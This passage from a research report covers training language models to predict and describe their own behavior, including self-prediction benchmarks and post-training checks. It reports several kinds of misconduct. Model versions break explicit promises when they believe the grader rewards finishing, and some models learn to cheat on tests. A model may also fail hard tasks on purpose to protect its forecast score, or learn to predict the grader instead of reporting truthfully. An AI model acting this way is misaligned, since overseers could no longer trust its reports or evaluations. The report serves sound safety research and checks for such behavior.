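Developers can also train a model directly on questions about its own behavior. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, built a benchmark with nine types of question, such as whether editing a prompt would change the model's answer or how often its code would use a certain feature. They measured the behavior by running the model repeatedly, and scored the model's answers by how much they improved on a simple guess based on overall frequencies.

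Strong models made mistakes when predicting their own behavior on simple tasks. Adding a short misleading statement to an arithmetic problem changed GPT-5.5's answer from 623 to 622 in 9 of 10 trials and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all 10, but both models predicted that their answers would stay the same. Claude Opus 4.7 gave a 92% chance that its solution to a programming problem would use certain built-in functions, but it used them in one of five attempts.

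Zeng and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to reward accurate self-descriptions. The average score improved for all three model families (Llama, Qwen and GPT-OSS). Training on one type of question often helped with others, though unevenly. Training on long conversations with tools helped two models on the benchmark's short tasks and hurt the third.

These gains need not come from a model's privileged access to itself. Zeng and colleagues found no consistent advantage for models predicting their own behavior, and a trained Qwen model could predict Llama's behavior better than a trained Llama model did. A developer could therefore also train a different model to forecast the system's behavior.

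For most questions, Zeng and colleagues measured the model's behavior once, before training, and used those measurements as the right answers throughout. This keeps the model from getting a higher reward by changing its behavior to fit its description. But its behavior may still change during training, making the answers outdated. When the researchers measured the behavior again at intervals during training, the results were not significantly different.

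Blandfort and Pawar did find such a change. They trained four models on records of the models' own answers, using supervised examples instead of rewards. Each example showed the model several questions and asked how many out of 100 similar ones it would answer with "yes", with the measured number as the correct reply. They then tested the models on a tendency to agree, meaning how much more often a model accepts a statement about its behavior when accepting means answering "yes" than when it means answering "no". The models predicted this gap for 40 question categories that were not in the training data.

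All four models became better at predicting their own behavior. The correlation between DeepSeek V4 Flash's predictions and its behavior rose from −0.17 to about 0.7. But the training also changed the tendency they were predicting, by an average of 4 percentage points for DeepSeek, 5 for Gemma, 12 for Qwen and 27 for Llama. As a result, Llama's new description partly described the model as it was before the training. A developer could measure the behavior again and repeat the training, but this will produce an accurate description only if the behavior stabilizes.

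Part of Gemma's apparent gain in self-knowledge arose because training made its behavior more typical of other models. On the test of demographic bias, the correlation between Gemma's claims and its behavior rose by 0.41, but the correlation between other models' average behavior and Gemma's also rose, by 0.12. Only the remaining 0.29 could reflect better self-knowledge. The same calculation leaves 0.09 for Llama.

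The gains were also narrow. In a separate experiment, Blandfort and Pawar trained models to predict a feature of their next answer, such as its second word. Llama's accuracy on new categories rose from 46% to 74%, but the average correlation for its claims about how often it does things rose only from 0.18 to 0.19.

### When the model learns to please the grader

All these rewards depend on a grader, the process that decides whether an answer was right or a rule was broken. A model might learn to do what the grader rewards even when its developers or users want something else. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). It is hard to observe because a reward-seeking model acts like a well-behaved one as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior.

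The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader valued finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. They then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. The prompt did not state the grader's preference, because a model might then recognize the task as a test.

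The method was applied to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The late version of o3 was honest or dishonest depending almost entirely on what it believed the grader would reward. Across 14 coding tests, the tendency to side with the grader grew on average during the training run, though not equally on every test. In another experiment, training the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points. The o3 results come from unfinished versions, so they don't show how strongly a released model would respond to the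 grader's preference.

A reward-seeking model trained to report its violations accurately may instead learn to predict what the grader will find. Its claims would look accurate in any evaluation that uses the same grader, but could be wrong where the grader misses violations or is absent. More training with that grader wouldn't reveal the problem, because the model would already be receiving the maximum reward.

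### Checks to run after training

Developers should keep a copy of the model from before the training and give both versions the same new tasks. They should compare success rates separately for easy and hard tasks, because the model may deliberately fail mostly on the hard ones. If success on hard tasks fell from 21% to 10%, as it did with the doubled Brier penalty, a comparison on 200 hard tasks would detect the drop about nine times out of ten. Another warning sign is a cluster of failed tasks for which the model forecast a 0% chance of success. Developers should also repeat some tasks without asking for a forecast. If the success rate recovers, the model was probably failing on purpose to protect its score. If it doesn't recover, deliberate failure is still possible, because a habit learned in training could persist.

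The developer then has to measure conduct again, because the old violation rates were measured before the model changed. Scoring the new claims against both sets of rates shows whether the model is describing its present or past behavior. The accuracy score can improve even as conduct gets worse, if violations become more common and more predictable.

Some of the new tasks should be of a kind absent from training, and the model's claims about them should at least beat a constant forecast of the success rate on those tasks. Wu and colleagues' model improved greatly on SimpleQA but still did not beat the constant forecast. The developer should also check some outcomes with a method that was not used to compute the reward. For example, if a model judge did the grading, human reviewers could read the logs. If the claims match the judge's verdicts much better than the reviewers', the model has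 probably learned to predict the judge.
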